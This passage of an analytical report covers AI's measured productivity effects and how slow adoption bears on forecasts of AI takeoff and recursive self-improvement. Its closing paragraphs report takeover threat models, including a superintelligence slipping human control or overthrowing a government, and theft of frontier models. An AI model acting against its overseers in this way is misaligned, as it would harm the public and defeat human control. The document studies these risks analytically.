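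Their forecast lies between those of two well-known studies. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani estimated that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth for a decade.

### From code to software people use

Programming is one of the best places to look for a larger effect, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each stage of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief had told them to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output by counting pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code.

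The developers reached the target in the tenth month. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with experience, doubling after roughly nine months. The added changes were larger than before, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of it. Junior and senior staff had similar gains. The gains were concentrated in newer parts of the code and barely visible in older parts, although the developers had the same AI tools for both.

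The number of changes each reviewer handled doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than human reviewers did, and human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but the data end in April 2026, when AI was writing about 90% of the changes, so faults from the busiest months had little time to appear.

Developers also chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain. He and colleagues regard the company's results as an upper bound, because it paid for unlimited use and encouraged experiments. Their study follows changes only until they enter the company's code, so it does not show whether customers got twice as many useful features.

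*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the work to later stages. It compares more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Increase after adopting all three tools |
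|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 17 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests | About 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 30% |

Some of the fall between the first two rows was to be expected, because more code does not necessarily mean more useful work. The fall from commits to releases is more informative. Demirer and colleagues attribute it to weak links, the stages where people still have to review, combine and publish the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage.

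The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 across four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, though hardly at all in one of them. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, has not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of apps find almost no audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. People also have limited time to use apps, and better programming tools cannot increase it.

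Downloads are a reasonable test for a game but a poor one for software that a company writes for its own use, such as an insurer's claims program. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out most in-house software. This omission may be important, since 32% of respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with AI (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*).

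### The national figures

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate. Axios attributed the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by AI infrastructure construction. Building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone later gets more work done with it.

Output per hour is a better guide to the benefits of using AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier in nonfarm businesses. That growth rate is at the low end of the range over the past two years, but above the average of about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the recent improvement probably reflects factors that predate the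 spread of generative AI. They find that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far, although they expect it to become large and lasting.

The national figures can't rule out a moderate effect. The time workers say AI saves them rose from 1.4% of hours in late 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026, about half a percentage point a year. If firms had turned all of that time into extra output, AI would already account for about a quarter of productivity growth. If workers overestimate their savings or spend the time on other things, AI could account for almost none. Productivity growth often changes by a percentage point or more from one year to the next for other reasons, so the two cases are hard to tell apart.

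Companies' own statements are weak evidence of AI's effect on productivity. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, but they have an incentive to do so because investors like to hear that AI spending is paying off.

### Frey's case for disappointment

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) doubts that AI will match even the brief surge of the late 1990s and early 2000s, when American output per hour grew by about 3% a year. He argues that computers mostly did tasks they could perform reliably, such as arithmetic and finding documents, whereas AI produces text and code that can be wrong in plausible ways. Someone who knows enough to find the mistakes therefore has to check its output, a burden Frey calls the "verification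 tax".

Suppose a lawyer takes five hours to write a contract. If AI drafts it in a few minutes and she needs three hours to check the draft, she saves nearly two hours. A faster model would save her at most a few more minutes. To save her much more time, a model would have to make so few mistakes that she could safely check less.

Frey's examples include an emergency court motion from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained invented citations, which opposing lawyers found before the firm did. He also cites a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI. He worries that firms will hire fewer junior staff and so train fewer people who can later check AI's work.

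The trial used tools from early 2025, and the company that He and colleagues studied doubled its code changes a year later. Review became the bottleneck there, as Frey would expect, but the company responded by automating much of it. Organisations also rarely check everything that people do. An insurer might have a manager review one claim in twenty, and it could do the same with an AI agent once it knew how often the agent was wrong and what the errors cost. The burden of checking is likely to stay high where a single mistake can do serious harm, as in court or in surgery.

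Frey's productivity figures are weaker evidence. He contrasts 1.8% growth in output per hour in the fourth quarter of 2025 with 0.2% growth in a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. The first figure is an annualised rate for one quarter, while the second covers a whole year. The Fed's measure is also of total factor productivity, which excludes gains from extra equipment. Harder work therefore does not explain all of the difference between the two figures.

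### Three readings and how to test them

Suppose an insurer's claims clerks each save two hours a week by using AI to draft letters, but sales per employee do not change. There are three plausible explanations:

- **Complements still being built.** Every claim still waits for the same weekly approval meeting, so faster letters do not settle claims sooner. The gain will come when the insurer redesigns the process, as in a productivity J-curve.
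- **Small true gains.** Letters were never a large part of the work, and the clerks spend much of the time they save checking drafts.
- **Gains not measured.** Customers get quicker and clearer answers, but they pay the same premiums, so the improvement does not appear in sales.

National accounts could miss gains in software too. Statisticians value the programs that firms write for themselves mostly by what they cost to make. If an insurer stops paying $1 million for a package and builds an equivalent with AI for $100,000, measured investment can fall by up to $900,000, even though the insurer's software is just as good. The price index would have to reflect the lower cost to correct this. The accounts also largely leave out the benefit people get from free chatbots at home, where about half of working-age American adults use generative AI.

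The explanations predict different things for the period to late 2028.

| Reading | What should happen by late 2028 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Complements still being built | Staff spend more time on redesign and training; firms that reorganised early pull ahead | Little redesign work, or early reorganisers no better off |
| Small true gains | Reported time savings level off; early adopters stay level with similar firms | Growing gains at firms that have used AI for several years |
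| Gains not measured | Claims settled, waiting times or error rates improve while sales per employee do not | No improvement in direct counts of work done |

National productivity is a poor test of AI's effect over so short a period. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, output per hour will be only 1% higher after two years than it would otherwise have been. If the J-curve applies, growth could stay ordinary for longer than two years. In *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, the economist Nicholas Bloom says major technologies usually take more than ten years to affect the whole economy substantially, though many people expect generative AI to do so within five.

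The repeated surveys should be more useful. If the time workers save keeps growing at its recent pace, it will reach about 3.2% of hours by mid-2028. The time saved hardly changed between the first and second quarters of 2026, but one quarter is too short to show that growth has stopped. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year. If executives' forecasts are right, the share of them who see no effect on productivity should fall from 89% towards 60% by about the end of 2028.

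Neither survey can distinguish a lack of complements from a failure to measure gains. To do that, researchers need data from inside firms on both the hours staff spend on redesign and the amount of work they complete. If an insurer's clerks already settle more claims per hour, for example, the gain exists but doesn't appear in the sales figures. If they settle no more claims but managers are busy rebuilding the process, the gain may still come.

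Comparisons between early and late adopters can overstate AI's effect on productivity, because more productive firms were more likely to adopt it. A firm could avoid this problem by introducing the same AI agent in a randomly chosen half of its offices and redesigning the work in half of those. If the agent raised output only in the redesigned offices, missing complements would be the best explanation for the lack of gains in the other offices that received it.

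The software studies favour the first interpretation for programming. The same tools helped much more with new code than with old code, and the gains grew over months of use. The studies also suggest that the immediate gain in finished products is small. Outside programming, there is too little evidence to choose an interpretation, and the small rise in hours per user suggests that most workplaces have not yet reorganised much.

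Better models will complicate the test. A model that learned on the job could raise output by 2028 whichever reading of 2026 was right, because it might both do more of the work and need less help from the firm. Researchers would then have to compare firms using the same model at the same time, instead of comparing 2028 with 2026.

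## What missing complements do to takeoff forecasts

Growth depends on how much AI could eventually add to output and on how quickly firms and governments absorb it. If the eventual gain is very large, the economy can grow very fast even when absorption is slow. So the small gains measured so far don't necessarily mean that even very capable AI would change the economy slowly.

### Closing 5% of the gap

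Suppose AI could raise output tenfold if every complement were in place, and the economy closes 5% of the remaining gap to that level each year. The gap is measured in logarithms, so equal steps are equal percentage gains. Output grows by 12% in the first year (10^0.05 ≈ 1.12), on top of any ordinary growth, even though the economy needs 13.5 years to close half of the gap. Growth slows as the gap shrinks, but it is still 7.5% in the tenth year.

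Explosive growth requires the economy to absorb AI quickly, especially if AI's potential gain is small. If AI could raise output tenfold, 30% growth in the first year would require closing 11.4% of the gap between current and potential output, measured in logs. At that rate, the gap halves in about 5.7 years. If AI could only double output, the gap would have to halve in about 1.5 years to produce the same first-year growth.

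| What AI could eventually do to output | First-year growth if 5% of the gap closes | How quickly the gap must halve for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Double it | 3.5% | 1.5 years |
| Raise it fourfold | 7% | 3.3 years |
| Raise it tenfold | 12% | 5.7 years |
| Raise it a hundredfold | 26% | 11.8 years |

The fourfold case is close to Davidson's estimate of what unlimited cognitive labour could do with today's technology and machines. AI that did only office work would have to spread very quickly to cause explosive growth, but if AI also invented new technology and built machines, as in the industrial explosion, it could cause explosive growth even while many firms were slow to adopt it.

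First-year growth depends heavily on how absorption works. With the same tenfold potential and the same 5% absorption rate, the Nelson and Phelps equation gives growth of 45%, because it closes a share of the absolute gap, while the logistic version gives 4.5%. Nobody has data on a gap this large, so the arithmetic can't predict the growth rate, but it does show that slow absorption does not rule out fast growth.

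### Where forecasters put the delay

Davidson's compute-centric model multiplies computing power by the quality of the algorithms to get "effective compute", which determines the share of tasks AI can do. Automating those tasks then feeds back into investment and research.

The model leaves out delays in moving workers to new tasks. When AI takes over 20% of tasks, the people who did them immediately start work on the other 80%, so nobody is unemployed until AI can do everything. This simplification is reasonable for a tool that speeds up part of a programmer's job, but much less so for one that replaces lorry drivers, who would need new jobs and perhaps new homes.

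Adding such delays would slow the model's takeoff, but Davidson expects them to matter more for the general economy than for AI research, where AI tends to take over parts of jobs. In his model, spending on AI speeds up once enough companies and governments recognise its potential, regardless of expected profits. A longer lag before AI pays off would therefore postpone the rise in output but leave the capability takeoff largely unchanged. If developers could not raise money without revenue, the lag would slow both.

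Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, included more of these frictions in its model, *GATE* (2025). In *GATE*, investment also increases effective compute, which automates tasks and raises output, but expanding computing power or other capital quickly incurs adjustment costs. Raising those costs should spread investment over more years. This should slow AI's development as well as its use, because the costs apply to computing power too.

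*GATE* includes two extreme cases for workers displaced by AI. If AI takes over the work of 20 people in an economy of 100, in the first case all 20 move to the remaining tasks, which then have 25% more labour. In the second, all 20 leave the labour force, and the remaining tasks get no extra labour. If retraining is slow, a real economy would start near the second case and move towards the first as workers retrain.

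In other ways the model probably makes absorption too easy. An imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions for society's benefit. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance what AI will be able to do, so it can start building power stations before anyone needs them. A hospital board can't plan with that foresight, and it also has to work out new procedures, which the model doesn't treat as a separate stage. An optional extension makes the planner uncertain about AI's progress, which tends to reduce early investment.

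Daron Acemoglu's forecast and a rival one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel are much simpler. Both multiply four numbers to estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists their inputs side by side.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
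| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Only the second input depends much on missing complements, because automating a task may be unprofitable if the firm would have to rebuild so much around it. With Aghion and Bunel's figure of 50%, Acemoglu's estimate would have been 1.4%. Even if firms automated every exposed task within the decade, it would have been only 2.9%. Most of the tenfold disagreement is therefore about how many tasks AI can help with and how much it saves on each.

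The formula hardly depends on time. If the same gain took twenty years instead of ten, the annual effect would halve and the total would stay the same. Korinek and colleagues treat time more explicitly, because one of their inputs is the share of suitable cases that AI has reached by 2030. In the middle of their three scenarios, that share is 40% and productivity rises by 3.1% over six years. If AI reached only 20% of cases, the gain would be about half as large. None of these calculations includes the feedback from AI to AI research, so they are of little use for forecasting a takeoff.

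### AI research needs little outside adoption

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people often make together: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly afterwards. Slow adoption by hospitals and insurers is a strong objection to the third claim but a weak one to the first two, because a laboratory can use its own model the day training ends, without needing a regulator's approval or a customer's agreement.

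AI research has its own scarce complement, computing power for experiments. A laboratory whose AI systems suggest twice as many improvements still has to test them on the same chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and that nearly all the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

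Better judgement about which experiments to run could help laboratories waste fewer chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by people and by Claude. Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The comparison doesn't show how many chips better decisions would save. AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

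The models' research skills are uneven. In developers' own tests from 2026, they generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they often failed at complex debugging. It is also unclear how much extra research labour of any kind can make up for a shortage of experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

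Such help leads to a runaway process only if the feedback is strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in computing power or human staff. They measure capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. By their figures, making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. For progress to sustain itself, that gain must multiply research effort by at least 2.7, an increase of about 15% per point.

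The actual return seems to have been lower. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the index rose by 16 points. If Anthropic's researchers became four times as productive over that period, as they reported, the gain was about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become roughly nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but they also think the return per point is rising, so the average may understate the current return.

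Feedback could also be strong for a while and then run out. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, making one of them free halves the total cost, and further work on it saves nothing more. AI may be especially good at speeding up the parts of training where a computer can check the result, which would produce a burst of progress that ends when the other parts dominate the cost.

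*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits AI's contribution to research into capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency, how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. Both have to improve quickly, because the tasks that still need people limit progress if only efficiency improves, and a laboratory that gains only capability has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

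In the main calibration, each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling that self-sustaining progress requires. Capability exceeds its own threshold comfortably. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and progress became self-sustaining in 49% of them. The input ranges reflect how much published estimates disagree, so the 49% is not the probability that progress will become self-sustaining. Because the model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, a shortage of chips for experiments could prevent self-sustaining progress in some of the simulations that produced it.

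### Forecasts of 2027 and 2040

The AI Futures Project now expects the feedback to become very strong within about a year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means roughly a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

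Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. They calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speedup. Less than three months earlier, they had estimated the chance of such a large effect by November at under 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model.

The forecasts use different methods and give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. One extrapolates improvements in the models' research judgement, another uses the productivity gains that staff report, and a third uses Anthropic's figures for how much of its research it has automated. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods rely on recent data from one company and METR's estimate has a wide range.

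None of these methods depends much on adoption elsewhere. In an earlier forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) considered using AI developers' revenue to predict when AI would replace their software engineers, although they preferred to use the speed-up in coding. Revenue depends on customers, so if customers adopted AI slowly, a forecast based on revenue would tend to give too late a date.

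Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped build *GATE*, expects a much longer wait. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil gives around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. Erdil still expects AI to keep improving, and thinks that by the end of 2027 it will beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

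Erdil says he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how likely a "software-only singularity" is. This would be a feedback loop in which AI improves itself many times over with roughly fixed computing power and outside data. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI does all the research, progress will probably accelerate enough to remove most of AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does. Erdil doesn't think the evidence supports much confidence in that.

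Absorption therefore accounts for almost none of their disagreement about the next three years, because how quickly insurers reorganise has no direct bearing on whether software can improve itself on existing chips. Absorption matters more for the years between 2029 and 2040. If AI needs much more computing power and real-world data to keep improving, someone has to build and pay for the data centres, and customers' willingness to use AI will affect how soon that happens. Full automation also includes physical work, which needs robots. Erdil's later date probably includes some of these delays, but a single date can't show how much.

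Forecasts of late automation are easy to mistake for forecasts of slow adoption. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this 69-year gap to the time needed for economic deployment. However, the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases, so the gap is mostly evidence that people answer differently when a question mentions occupations instead of tasks.

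### When capability runs ahead of impact

If capability improves much faster than the economy can absorb it, growth in output will be a late sign of AI's progress. Suppose the output that AI makes possible grows at a constant rate to ten times its initial level over ten years, and the economy again closes 5% of the gap each year. After three years, AI could double output but would have raised it by only 7%. A government that waited for unmistakable growth would be responding to the AI of several years earlier.

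Sarma and colleagues suggest that security measures should respond to what AI can do, while policies on jobs and education can follow its measured economic effects, which leave more time to adjust. This is sensible if the effects build up gradually. But productivity statistics would be almost useless for timing a response to the risk of an intelligence explosion. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to act on that risk, as Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close*.

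The effects may not build up gradually, because unused AI capability accumulates. By the tenth year of the same example, output is 1.7 times its old level, and AI could still raise it almost sixfold from there. At the old rate of absorption, output would grow by about 9% the next year. If the rate rose to 20% because some widespread obstacle disappeared, output would grow by 42%, even if the models did not improve.

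No single obstacle seems to hold back AI adoption across the whole economy. Hospitals are waiting for approval, factories for robots and insurers for somebody to accept liability, and these delays will probably end at different times. A sudden jump in adoption therefore seems more likely within one industry than across the economy. A change in liability law, for example, could let every insurer start using agents that had been ready for years. A model that could learn on the job might come closest to causing an economy-wide jump, since it would remove much of the work of adapting AI to each firm.

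The gap could also slow progress in AI capabilities by leaving developers short of money. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still fund much of their spending. A developer that spends $30 billion a year and earns $10 billion has to raise $20 billion. If both figures triple each year, it has to raise $180 billion two years later. If spending still triples but revenue only doubles each year because customers are slow to reorganise, it has to raise $230 billion.

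Investors may be willing to pay if they expect very large profits later, but they could lose patience before the complements are in place. Better algorithms would not fully make up for fewer chips, because some algorithmic improvements help only in larger training runs. Funding matters much less if the AI Futures Project's timeline is right, since developers would need to keep investors' confidence for only another year or so. On Erdil's timeline, they might need to keep it for more than a decade, and slow absorption could then delay the capability takeoff by years.

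Some dangerous uses of AI need very little from the rest of the economy. Cyberattackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, but defenders do, so missing complements can hurt defence more than attack. But somebody who used AI to design a pathogen would still need a laboratory, materials and practical skill to make it.

The most extreme concern is AI that acts against people's wishes. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, puts the chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year at one in three if nobody slows down. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises his argument that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it. This scenario depends on a very fast capability takeoff, so it is far from certain. But slow adoption by hospitals and insurers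 would do little to prevent it, because the system would need only the developer's own chips and some way to influence the outside world.

Theft could give a rival the same ability without years of research. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model. The rival would still need enough chips to run the model, but would not have to wait for anyone else to adopt it.
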